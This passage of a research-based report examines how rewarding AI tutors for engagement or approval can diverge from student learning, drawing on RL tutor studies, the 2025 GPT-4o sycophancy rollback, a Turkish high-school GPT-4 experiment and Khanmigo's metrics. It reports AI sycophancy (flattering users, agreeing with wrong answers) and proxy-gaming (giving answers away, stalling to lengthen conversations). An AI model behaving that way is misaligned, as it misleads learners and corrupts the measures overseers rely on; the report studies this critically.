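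The researchers compared the resulting policy with the program's hand-written rules in a study of 72 undergraduates. The learned policy gave each learner an average of 43 guidance messages, compared with five under the old rules. Confidence rose by 0.53 on a seven-point scale with the learned policy and by 0.08 with the old rules. Test scores rose by 7.2 and 5.0 percentage points respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

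This could mean the messages made people overconfident. But Georgila and colleagues argue that confidence is valuable in this subject, since people who know how to respond to harassment at work may be too unsure of themselves to act. The study can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show whether the confidence part of the reward caused the change, since learners might feel more confident whenever a coach talks to them more.

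Studies of social robots test emotion-based rewards more directly. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose algorithm learned which emotional responses suited each child. The reward depended on how engaged and positive the child seemed from her face. Children learned new words, and those whose robot adapted to them became more positive than those whose robot did not. Better moods may make children more willing to practise, but they don't show that the adaptation helped them learn more words.

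Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, put learning into the reward as well. Their robot told stories to children aged four to six, asked questions along the way, and then invited the child to retell the story. The algorithm chose books by how hard their words and grammar were, and its reward was

reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

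with each part running from −100 to 100. The engagement part depended on whether the child answered the robot's questions and on how animated her face was by her own standards. A child who answered earned 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, depending on her expression, and a child who didn't answer earned between −100 and −25.

To score learning, software compared phrases in the child's retelling with the original story. No match earned −100 points. A match earned 0 if its words were familiar and its grammar easy, 50 if it had either a new word or harder grammar, and 100 if it had both. The researchers included engagement so that the algorithm wouldn't always pick the hardest book.

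With these weights, learning could count for more than excitement. A child who answered a question with little expression but used a new word in a demanding phrase produced a reward of 62.5, compared with 50 for an expressive child who answered but repeated only an easy phrase.

The three-month study involved 67 children who were bilingual or learning English. Children with the adaptive robot learned and retained more of the target words than children who heard a fixed sequence of books or had no robot. They also used more of the target grammar. This is encouraging evidence that children can learn more with a reward that includes engagement. But the study had no robot rewarded for learning alone, so the engagement half of the reward may have helped, made no difference or held the children back.

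Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, built a story-based program that taught primary school pupils about volume. An animated guide responded to a child's messages with a hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. The reward for each child was

reward = test improvement − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × "helpful" clicks − 8 if she quit

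The test had eight questions. Improvement was the number of questions the child got right after the lesson but not before, with no deduction for questions she newly got wrong. Ten clicks on a button that marked a reply as helpful were worth as much as one newly correct answer.

The penalty for quitting was as large as the reward for the greatest possible improvement on the test. Reducing the share of children who quit by ten percentage points would have raised the average reward by 0.8, close to the 0.84-question rise in the average test score in the main study. If many children had been quitting, the algorithm could have learned mainly to keep them from quitting, but about 95% of the children with the guide finished.

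Children with the guide improved by 0.84 questions, compared with 0.44 among children who did the same maths without the story or the guide. The difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in a small second study. Children who began with very low scores seemed to benefit more, but this pattern was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Even a clear benefit could have come from the story, or from having any guide at all.

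*Improving Student Engagement with the MathSpring Intelligent Tutoring System* (2025) describes an algorithm meant to discourage students from skipping problems or relying too much on hints in MathSpring, a maths tutor from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The algorithm learned from over 300,000 student interactions to assign problems based on skill and signs of disengagement. In the existing logs, only about 10% of interactions led from an unsolved problem to a solved one. The developers still planned to evaluate long-term effectiveness and learning, so the work doesn't establish whether keeping students engaged this way teaches them more maths.

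Leaving engagement out of the reward doesn't guarantee a better tutor. *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) describes a reading app that was rewarded for children's correct answers, with a smaller reward if the child had made many mistakes in the current game. Over five weeks, 56 German primary school pupils used either this version or one with feedback rules written by experts. Reading improved about equally in both groups, and motivation fell in both.

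Riedmann and colleagues also cite a review in which 21 of 36 studies found that a policy learned by reinforcement significantly beat every alternative tested. In 71% of the successful studies, the alternatives were random choices or other learned policies, not rules written by experts, so the winning policies in those studies may still be worse than what a good teacher would have designed.

### Which harms have researchers shown?

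None of these studies randomly assigned students to otherwise identical systems, one rewarded for engagement and one for learning. The harm in the invented example, where a system learns to avoid useful confusion, is therefore inferred from the experiment in which worked errors seemed to confuse pupils more but raised their scores a week later, and from the tendency of algorithms to find whatever earns the most reward. The inference is reasonable, but how often the problem arises will depend on which lessons a system can choose from and how its developers weight the reward.

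The clearest evidence of harm in real students comes from the number-line game, where students learned more slowly with large targets. Researchers chose the game's designs at random, but an algorithm rewarded for play would have picked the ones with slower learning. Schmucker and colleagues found that the help that best fixes the current answer isn't always best for the rest of the session. That harm is smaller, and it came from rewarding short-term performance rather than engagement.

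Simulations can test a reward without risk to anyone, but their results depend on how the simulated student works. In *PedagoReLearn* (2026), an algorithm chose whether to teach, quiz or review. It lost one point for every step, gained one for each correct quiz answer, and gained 500 when the student mastered the material. A correct quiz answer therefore made up for the point lost on that step, while teaching and reviewing always lost a point. The student reached mastery in about 26 steps instead of 37, and the algorithm came to choose quizzes more often than teaching or review.

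The shift was small, with quizzes making up 36–39% of the tutor's choices, compared with 33% if all three activities had been equally common. The simulation also didn't model forgetting, so review had much less value than it would for a real student. It shows how a reward can push a tutor towards one kind of activity, but not that the resulting lessons would harm anyone.

### The case for rewarding engagement

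Students who leave a course stop learning from it, so an engagement reward could raise total learning even if it lowers learning per lesson. Suppose a course has ten lessons like the ones in the invented example. If every lesson is like A, nobody drops out and each student gains 50 points in total. If every lesson is like B, some students get fed up and leave during a lesson, gaining nothing from that lesson or later ones.

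If 10% of the remaining students leave during each B lesson, the average gain per student who started is about 70 points, so B is still better. If 20% leave during each lesson, the average falls to about 43 points and A is better. Rewarding engagement may therefore make sense over a whole course, even though it seemed a mistake for one lesson, depending on how many students leave because of the confusion.

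The same reasoning applies to the number-line game. In the first experiment, the easiest version led players to make 34% more attempts than the hardest did. If learning were proportional to practice, players of the easiest version would learn more overall as long as each attempt taught them at least three quarters as much. But people usually improve more slowly as they practise, so the extra attempts would probably teach them less than the earlier ones. The experiments didn't measure which version taught players more in total.

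*Emotionally-Aware Intelligent Tutoring Through Affective Computing and Reinforcement Learning* (Sudharsan, Yogesh and Priyadharshinin, 2026) reports a result that would support this defence. The system's reward was a weighted sum of learning, engagement and well-being, though the paper doesn't give the weights. The study randomly assigned 250 undergraduates to this system or to one that ignored emotion. Students using the emotion-aware system improved by 42% and worked for 14.2 hours, while the other group improved by 30% and worked for 10.5 hours. Both groups improved by about 3 percentage points per hour, which is what we would expect if the emotion-aware system worked mainly by getting students to practise more.

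This study warrants caution. Sudharsan and colleagues describe students using the system for at least three hours a week throughout a semester, which is hard to reconcile with totals of 10 to 14 hours of active work. They also give two different lists of the emotions the system detects. The extra time may not explain the gains of the students who worked longer, since the system also changed the difficulty of problems and the help it gave.

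Engagement rewards are easiest to justify when the system's action only affects whether a student starts work. Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied bandit algorithms, which send more students the version of a reminder that seems to be working best. The language-learning app Duolingo has also used a bandit algorithm to choose its reminders. A reminder doesn't replace a hard lesson with an easy one, so it is less likely to reduce what students learn from each lesson. It could still do harm if it led people to open the app for a trivial exercise when they would otherwise have studied properly.

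Yanez and colleagues also warn that such an algorithm may settle on one version before there is enough data to show whether the versions really differ. They therefore consider sending some reminders at random throughout. This would also help developers check whether the reminders that bring back the most students lead to better test results.

The defence is weaker where the timetable fixes how long students practise. In the Tennessee schools, for example, nearly all pupils attended the remedial maths sessions with or without Khan Academy. A more entertaining program could hardly have raised attendance, so its value would have depended on what pupils learned in the sessions.

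## Do AI tutors built on language models please students without teaching them?

Many students now get help from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write more of it. Companies train the models partly on whether people like their replies. Approval differs from engagement as a reward, but it raises a similar worry that a chatbot could learn to satisfy students without teaching them.

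### How approval becomes a reward

After its first training, a language model can continue a text but often answers questions badly, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

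If the two replies have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If 70% of people prefer A, its score has to be about 0.85 higher than B's to match. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to write replies with high scores.

Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for help with 3/4 + 1/6. Reply A converts both fractions to twelfths and gives the answer, 11/12. Reply B asks which number 4 and 6 both divide into. If most pupils prefer A, training on their choices but not their test results will push the chatbot towards giving answers, even if pupils who get B would do better on a test next week.

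A pupil with six more questions to do before bed may reasonably prefer A because they care more about finishing than about learning fractions. Others may want to learn but mistake the effort B demands for a sign that it isn't working, as many people did with interleaved practice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast current AI systems with a good mentor, who puts a person's growth ahead of immediate results.

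This argument shows only how the problem could arise. The people who compare replies for AI companies are often paid adults rather than pupils, and they may favour the reply that teaches if the message clearly comes from a child doing homework. Most users who ask a chatbot a question want the answer.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of approval distorting a chatbot's behaviour comes from outside education. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

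OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines many reward signals, such as whether replies are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

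Before the release, a few users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Approval therefore misled the company when it chose to release the model, and probably during training too.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also didn't measure whether anyone learned less. A flattering chatbot might even keep a discouraged student working.

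The more direct danger for students is a tutor that agrees with their mistakes. A pupil might try to add 3/4 and 1/6 by adding the numerators and the denominators, then ask, "It's 4/10, right?" *Check My Work?* (2025) tested models with simulated students who mentioned an answer. Mentioning the right answer raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, by up to 15%, and mentioning a wrong one lowered it by up to 15%. The accuracy of more capable models changed less.

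*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) warns that such feedback could reinforce false beliefs and widen the gap between students, because those who know less suggest more wrong answers. This is plausible, but simulated students can't learn, so testing it would require an experiment with real students.

### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on AI tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which reports the experiment, appeared in a scientific journal in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

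About fifty maths classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second also had a plain tutor, a chat window running GPT-4 with instructions to help with the problem and follow the pupil's requests carefully. A third had a guarded tutor, which used the same model but also received the correct solution and a list, supplied by teachers, of common mistakes. Its instructions were to ask for the pupil's own work first, give hints and never reveal the full solution.

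| | Textbook and notes | Plain tutor | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

These scores take pupils' earlier grades into account. The plain tutor raised practice scores by 48% relative to the textbook group, and the guarded tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain tutor scored 17% (about 0.2 SD) lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

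After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked pupils how much they had learned and how well they had done. Pupils with the plain tutor did not report learning less or doing worse than the textbook group, though the survey was too imprecise to rule out that they had noticed a small loss. Pupils with the guarded tutor rated their exam performance higher than the textbook group rated its own, and found the practice more useful, although their scores were no higher. Both AI groups were also willing to give up a few more minutes of exam time for AI help than the textbook group was.

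The guarded tutor better illustrates the problem with judging a tutor by its popularity. It avoided the harm and pupils valued it, but it taught them no more than a textbook did. They also looked more engaged than pupils with the plain tutor, sending more messages per problem and spending 13% more time in the program.

The plain tutor seems to have done harm because pupils copied its answers, rather than because its mistakes misled them. It did make many mistakes. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no clear sign that pupils did worst on exam problems that matched the ones where the tutor reasoned badly, as they should have if wrong explanations had misled them. Pupils also seemed to miss simple arithmetic errors as often as errors of reasoning, which suggests that they were copying.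 They most commonly opened by asking for the answer or pasting in the question.

Current models would get far more of these problems right, which would raise practice scores with a plain tutor but wouldn't help pupils learn more from copying. The exams came straight after practice, so the study doesn't measure what pupils remembered later. Only the guarded tutor had the solutions, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the two tutors to giving hints instead of answers.

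### Students who learned more with AI

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) published a much more favourable result from an experiment in a Harvard physics course. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports the experiment's preliminary findings for 194 students. One group had an active class while the other worked at home with an AI tutor, and the groups swapped the following week. Instructors had written the tutor detailed instructions for each lesson.

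Students scored an average of 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. Their gains from the pretest were about twice as large with the AI, which implies a pretest average of around 2.8. They also reported more engagement and motivation with the AI, but the article gives no figure for engagement. Despite the headline, it was the learning gains that doubled.

Kestin and Miller had also worked on the earlier Harvard experiment in which students learned more from an active class but felt they had learned more from a lecture. This time, students learned more from the lesson they also found more appealing. The AI may not account for all of the improvement, because students at home could also work at their own pace. Harvard quotes Miller as explaining that well-prepared students are sometimes bored in class while others struggle to keep up.

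Even an ordinary chatbot can help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and most of them used ChatGPT. All the students then took a short test without AI, and most returned about a week later for another test.

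| | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|
| Test score the same day | +0.28 SD |
| Test score a week later | +0.21 SD (p = 0.07) |
| Self-assessed knowledge the same day | −0.1 points out of 10 (not significant) |
| Enjoyment | +0.6 points out of 10 (p = 0.06) |

These students learned more without feeling that they knew more, the reverse of what happened with the guarded tutor in Turkey. The first result is less certain because students with AI were more likely to admit breaking the test rules. Leaving out those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so the gain a week later doesn't have this problem. That gain is also close to the 0.19 SD average that Contractor and Reyes calculate from 14 other experiments.

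The fixed time limit may explain part of the contrast with Turkey. Students with AI couldn't finish in five minutes and leave, and nearly all used most of the 35 minutes. They spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, but 9% had it do the work for them. Those students' essays were rated 1.5 SD above those of students without AI on the first day, and slightly below them a week later, when nobody had AI. Only about half a dozen students worked this way, and they chose to, so this is weak evidence that delegating the essay harmed their learning.

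Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared four kinds of help. They recruited 400 adults online who couldn't write an equation for a simple fencing problem, then gave them three similar problems to practise. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, a second also saw a standard explanation, and a third saw both plus an AI explanation of their own mistake. A fourth group talked to a Socratic tutor, which asked questions until they found the answer or had received six replies.

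In one problem, a yard with sides x and y had a 10-foot gate and 500 feet of fencing. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then how the gate would change it. The participant removed a whole side, so the tutor asked whether the gate took up all of that side. The participant then wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Conversations like this resolved 64% of the mistakes.

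Participants with the Socratic tutor scored 0.24 SD higher on harder versions of the practised problems than those who read explanations, and rated their preparation for the test 0.52 SD higher. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took about 13 minutes instead of seven. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would teach no more than the explanations and feel more burdensome. The test result was barely significant (p = 0.048), the test came minutes after practice, and the tutor made no detectable difference on two questions that went beyond the practised skills.

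This suggests that students don't always prefer to have the difficulty removed. They may dislike being stuck more than they dislike effort, and a good question can help them make progress without giving them the answer. However, the three groups that received some kind of explanation, including the Socratic group, rated their feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than students who saw only the correct answer did, without reliably scoring higher.

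In some of these experiments, students' feelings and test scores both improved, and in others only one of them did, so a developer couldn't have told from students' feelings alone which tutors taught them more.

### Useful feedback and copied answers

Developers could look at what students do with a tutor's feedback instead of asking whether they like it. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, tried this with 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could revise and resubmit.

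The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the later one first checked the student's code against a list of common misconceptions. Another language model rated each comment's teaching quality, such as whether it located the mistake and avoided giving the answer away. It also estimated uptake, the share of the comment's sentences that influenced the student's next revision, and success, the share of those sentences that the student applied correctly.

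The later tutor scored higher on most measures of teaching quality, and uptake was 9 to 21 percentage points higher on every assignment. Success rose clearly on the first two assignments but fell slightly on the fourth. Different students took the course each year, so something other than the tutor may have caused these changes.

Comments that were judged better generally had higher uptake, but they were not much more likely to lead to correct revisions. The main exception was comments that revealed the answer, which count as bad teaching but succeeded most often.

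| | Success when the tutor revealed the answer | Success when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 tutor | 68% | 51% |
| 2025 tutor | 79% | 53% |

Niousha and colleagues suggest that students copied the answers. The 2025 tutor revealed so few answers that its figure is based on at most about 25 comments, but the 2024 figure is based on many more. Rewarding a tutor for students' success on the next attempt would favor giving answers away.

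Students rated about 38% of the comments. Measures of teaching quality predicted these ratings about as badly as measures of uptake and success did. A model with teaching quality scored 0.0048, one with uptake and success scored 0.0047, and one with both scored 0.0064, where 0 means no improvement over a model with none of these measures and higher is better. Niousha and colleagues conclude that uptake and success are more strongly associated with the ratings than teaching quality is, but this is true only of some individual measures.

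The rating scale also tied helpfulness to whether the program now worked. The top rating was "helpful, all fixed" and the next was "helpful, not all fixed", so a student who had copied a working answer could honestly choose the top rating. The researchers don't treat these ratings as evidence of learning, which the study didn't measure.

### Engagement as a mark of a good tutor

Some evaluations of AI tutors count engagement as a quality of a good tutor. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people with teaching experience to compare human tutors with an AI tutor in 210 pairs of short maths conversations. The participants judged which tutor was more engaging, empathetic and concise, and which gave better support without revealing the answer. The AI tutor did better on all four, though its lead on engagement was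 not statistically significant.

The researchers justify including engagement by citing a meta-analysis by Lei, Cui and Zhou, which found a correlation between engagement and results, and two studies of AI tutors with similar findings. But that correlation comes from comparing students rather than tutors.

The measure in this study is also further from learning than the one in the meta-analysis. The students in the conversations were language models, so nobody could become engaged. The judges saw only the first five turns and were told to focus on what the tutor wrote. Their judgments would predict learning only if tutors that look engaging to teachers also engage real students, and if that engagement comes from thinking about maths rather than from something like jokes.

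Niousha and colleagues have a better reason for measuring engagement, which is that feedback can't help students who ignore it. This supports using uptake to find feedback that fails, but not treating more uptake as better, because copying an answer also counts as uptake.

### Which designs separate satisfaction from learning?

One way to check a measure is to ask what would happen to it if a tutor simply gave every answer away.

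| Measure | If the tutor gives answers away |
|---|---|
| Score during practice with the tutor | Rises, as with the plain tutor in Turkey |
| Success on the next attempt | Probably rises, as at Berkeley |
| Students' ratings | May stay the same or rise |
| Number of messages | Probably falls |
| Score on a later test without the tutor | Probably falls |

Counting messages would have correctly ranked the guarded tutor above the plain one in Turkey, but it would also have wrongly ranked the guarded tutor above a textbook that taught just as much. Only the unaided test was accurate in both comparisons.

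Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that many studies assess the quality of the teaching, far fewer measure what people learn, and fewer still test transfer or memory after a delay.

A test of learning can be as short as one question. A trial in British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), used the first question of the next unit. Students answered it correctly 66% of the time after help from an AI tutor supervised by human tutors, 61% after help from a human tutor alone, and 56% after a fixed hint. The uncertainty ranges for the two kinds of tutor overlap, so the supervised AI's lead over the human tutors is uncertain. Only 27 students answered the survey at the end, too few to say much about whether students most liked the help that taught them most.

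Having AI tutors refuse to give answers seems to prevent some harm, but the Turkish results suggest that it isn't enough to make students learn more. The Socratic tutor also required an attempt before it helped, stepped in after every mistake without being asked, and usually continued until the participant succeeded. Any of these features could explain its better result. So could the extra six minutes of practice, or the easier comparison, which was with explanations rather than a textbook and a teacher's review. An experiment could give two groups the same Socratic tutor for the same length of time, have it step in automatically for one group and only on request for the other, and test both a week later.

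## What could a system be rewarded for instead?

In the Turkish experiment, only the unaided test ranked both AI tutors and the textbook correctly, so the natural choice is to reward a system for students' scores on a later unaided test. But those scores arrive late and depend on many things besides the software. Developers can use quicker measures instead, though an algorithm could exploit any of them.

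### Tested learning

Suppose a tutor makes 20 choices during a unit and the student scores 70% on a test a month later. The score doesn't show whether the third choice was excellent, the twelfth harmful and the rest irrelevant. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. An algorithm can address this by comparing many students for whom the tutor chose differently at the same point, but luck makes the comparison noisy. A student who could answer 70% of all possible questions will still get five or fewer right on a ten-question test about one time in seven.

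Researchers at North Carolina State University tried quicker rewards in Deep Thought, a logic tutor that either shows students the worked solution to a problem or asks them to solve it. In *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework*, Shen (2018) trained two policies for making this choice, using records of 306 earlier students. Each of the tutor's six levels ends with a problem that students solve without help. One policy received a reward after every level, equal to the rise in score since the previous level. The other received a single reward at the end, equal to the rise in score from the first level to the last.

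Before discounting, the immediate and delayed rewards add up to the same total. If a student's level scores are 50, 60, 55, 70, 75 and 80, the changes are 10, −5, 15, 5 and 5, which sum to 30, the full rise from 50 to 80. But with immediate rewards, the algorithm produced 65 rules that called for a worked solution and 21 that called for solving the problem, while with the delayed reward it produced 18 and 48. The policies also relied on different measurements of the student, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

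Shen randomly assigned 106 students to one of these policies or to random choice. Among the 94 who finished, scores on a later class exam did not differ significantly (p = 0.27). Among students who had worked slowly on the first level, the immediate-reward group did better than the random-choice group, but the delayed-reward group did not. Shen attributes this to discounting, which shrinks a late reward to almost nothing for the earliest choices.

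That explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile. Each group of slow students had only 12 to 18 members, and Shen divided the students by speed afterwards. In an earlier experiment with a different policy, the faster students seemed to benefit instead.

Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, tried to turn a late reward into earlier ones. Using records of 786 students, they estimated how much each step had contributed to the final reward, assuming that the discounted contributions add up to that reward. For instance, if students who saw a worked solution after a mistake usually finished with high final rewards, that step would get more credit.

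In a spring 2018 trial that 74 students finished, a policy trained on the delayed reward did no better than random choice. In a trial with 84 students that autumn, a policy trained on the estimated contributions also did no better than random choice overall, but it helped students who had started strongly. The outcome was improvement per minute rather than improvement alone, and no trial compared the two policies directly. Early rewards make the algorithm's task easier, but neither set of experiments provides strong evidence that they lead to more learning.

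Late rewards can also work. In *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system* (2011), students whose tutor followed a learned policy called NormGain outperformed peers who were taught the same content with poorer tactics. A tutor's choices can therefore affect learning enough for an algorithm to detect the effect, at least when some of the alternatives are bad.

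A reward based on test scores also encourages teaching to the test. If every test asks students to add two fractions with small denominators, the system earns the most reward by drilling such sums and skipping what a fraction means. Developers can limit this by drawing new questions each time, including transfer problems, and keeping some questions out of the system's training data. These steps take lesson time and staff time.

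Designers also have to decide what to do about students who never take the test. If those students don't count toward the average, a policy can raise it by driving away the weakest. Shen's reward subtracted 300 points when a student quit, three times the highest possible level score. A penalty that large can outweigh anything the student learns, so it is safer to find and test a random sample of those who left.

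### Short-term predictors of later learning

Instead of waiting for a test, developers can predict its result. A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome from short-term measures. To build one, researchers take earlier students whose final scores they know and fit a formula, which might be

predicted exam score = 30 + 50 × (share of unaided answers correct) + 2 × (hours of practice)

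A student who answers 60% of questions correctly and practises for five hours has a predicted score of 70. If a new version of the program raises the share of correct answers to 70%, the predicted score rises by five points within weeks, and the developers don't have to wait for the exam.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. Assignment to the new version must be as good as random. The short-term measures must capture everything about the new version that affects the final outcome (surrogacy). The link between those measures and the outcome must be the same for the new students as for the earlier ones (comparability).

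Some education experiments have already violated the surrogacy assumption. In the decimals experiment, the benefit of worked errors became clear only a week later, so an index based on the first test would have missed most of it. In Turkey, the plain tutor raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, so an index based on practice would have shown a benefit. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

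Motivation can also cause a reversal, because a formula that attributes keen students' success to practice will exaggerate the effect of an extra hour. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can make an index overestimate long-term effects, even to the point where short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

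Technology companies have much more experience with these indices than schools do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. They thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, except when a change affects the quality of content. When Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

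*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared an index's predictions from 14 days of data with results at 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. Yet among changes that were worth launching by the 63-day results, the index identified only 79% or 65% (the paper reports both figures). Much of the agreement must therefore have come from changes for which neither method found an improvement. The index was also predicting a later value of the same measure it started from, which is easier than predicting an exam score from clicks.

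*Effective Evaluation of Online Learning Interventions with Surrogate Measures* used data from 31 online experiments and found that the best short-term substitute for posttest scores was whether a student got the next problem right. In *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data*, Gao, Leon and colleagues (2024) used logs of students' first two to five hours in a Ugandan reading game and two American maths tutoring programs to predict their test scores months later. These early logs predicted the scores about as well as the full logs did.

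A measure can predict final scores well and still make a poor reward, though. For one of the maths tutors, early logs accounted for about 40% of the variation in final scores, while a pretest alone accounted for up to 66%. Adding the logs to the best pretest model didn't improve its predictions. But a pretest can't be used to reward good teaching, because students take it before they use the software. The logs may also predict scores partly because they reflect what students already knew.

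An algorithm that optimizes an early measure can also stop it from predicting a later outcome. One workshop participant imagined a company that finds a correlation between engagement after 7 days and after 60 days, then sends every user a notification on day 7. This would raise engagement on day 7 but not on day 60. Similarly, a tutor could raise a student's success on the next problem by choosing easier problems.

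To check an index, developers have to randomly assign some students to the old and new versions, record the gain the index predicts, and give both groups an exam months later. Suppose the index predicts a gain of 0.15 SD. With 1,000 students in each group, the exam would measure the real gain to within about 0.09 SD, if every student took it and the researchers assigned students individually. An observed gain of 0.02 SD would then be strong evidence against the index. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that some long experiments are still necessary, and caution that an index that works for one kind of change may fail for another.

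### Cognitive engagement

Rewarding a tutor when students think seems safer than rewarding it when they click. Khan Academy measures students' thinking in Khanmigo, the AI tutor in the Tennessee trial. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* that cognitive engagement is the primary metric for Tutor Me, the feature where students bring their own problems. For the tutor that sits beside Khan Academy's exercises, the primary metric is whether the student gets the next problem right without help. The number of turns per conversation is only a secondary metric, and staff may accept a drop in it if a primary metric improves.

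A language model classifies students' messages using the ICAP framework. A request for the answer counts as passive, while explaining a step or drawing an inference counts as engaged. The classifier missed 17% of the messages that human experts labeled as engaged, and wrongly labeled 8% of the others as engaged. Once it is set up, it can label every conversation cheaply.

Khan Academy's staff try a change to Khanmigo on some conversations for a week or two and keep it if these metrics improve. They don't train Khanmigo to maximise the metrics directly, but selecting changes this way creates a similar, slower pressure. The table shows four of their experiments on the exercise tutor. A dash means Udeshi and colleagues report no significant change.

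| Change to the tutor | Final answer given away | Cognitive engagement | Turns per conversation | Next problem correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less guidance from the program that checks the maths | −85.5% | −18.1% | +7.7% | – |
| Newer model for checking the maths | – | +19.3% | −3.5% | +3.4% |
| Newer model for writing replies | −96.7% | – | +9.9% | – |
| Information on the student's prerequisite skills | – | – | – | +2.7% |

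In the first two experiments, cognitive engagement and the number of turns moved in opposite directions. Udeshi and colleagues think that in the first experiment, students who could no longer get the answer kept asking for it. Their conversations grew longer and contained less thought. A tutor rewarded for the number of turns would therefore earn more reward by stalling.

A tutor could also exploit the better metric. A student who has the answer has no reason to keep asking for it, so a tutor might raise its measured cognitive engagement by giving answers away, or by asking the student to explain things they already understand. Students also adapt. Whenever Khan Academy made the tutor better at withholding answers, some students soon found new ways to get them, which undid part of the improvement.

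Next-problem success has a different weakness. It counts only students who try another problem alone. If 100 students try and 60 succeed, the rate is 60%. If the 20 weakest leave before trying, and four of them would have succeeded, the rate rises to 70% (56 out of 80) although nobody has learned more. In *When the Finish Line Moves*, an observational study, students who got extra practice after a mistake did better on the next problem but were less likely to finish the assignment. The practice may well have helped, but some of the improvement could be due to which students stayed.

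The link from Khan Academy's metric to test scores is still mostly theoretical. Khan Academy expects a good tutor to prompt engaged conversations, which should build skills and so raise standardised test scores. Weatherholtz, Millwood Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations*, found that students who engaged more did better on the next problem. They had not yet separated learning from continued use of the tutor, or tested transfer to more distant problems. Motivation could also explain part of the correlation. Both primary metrics rose over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which Udeshi and colleagues attribute to more motivated students choosing to work during the holidays.

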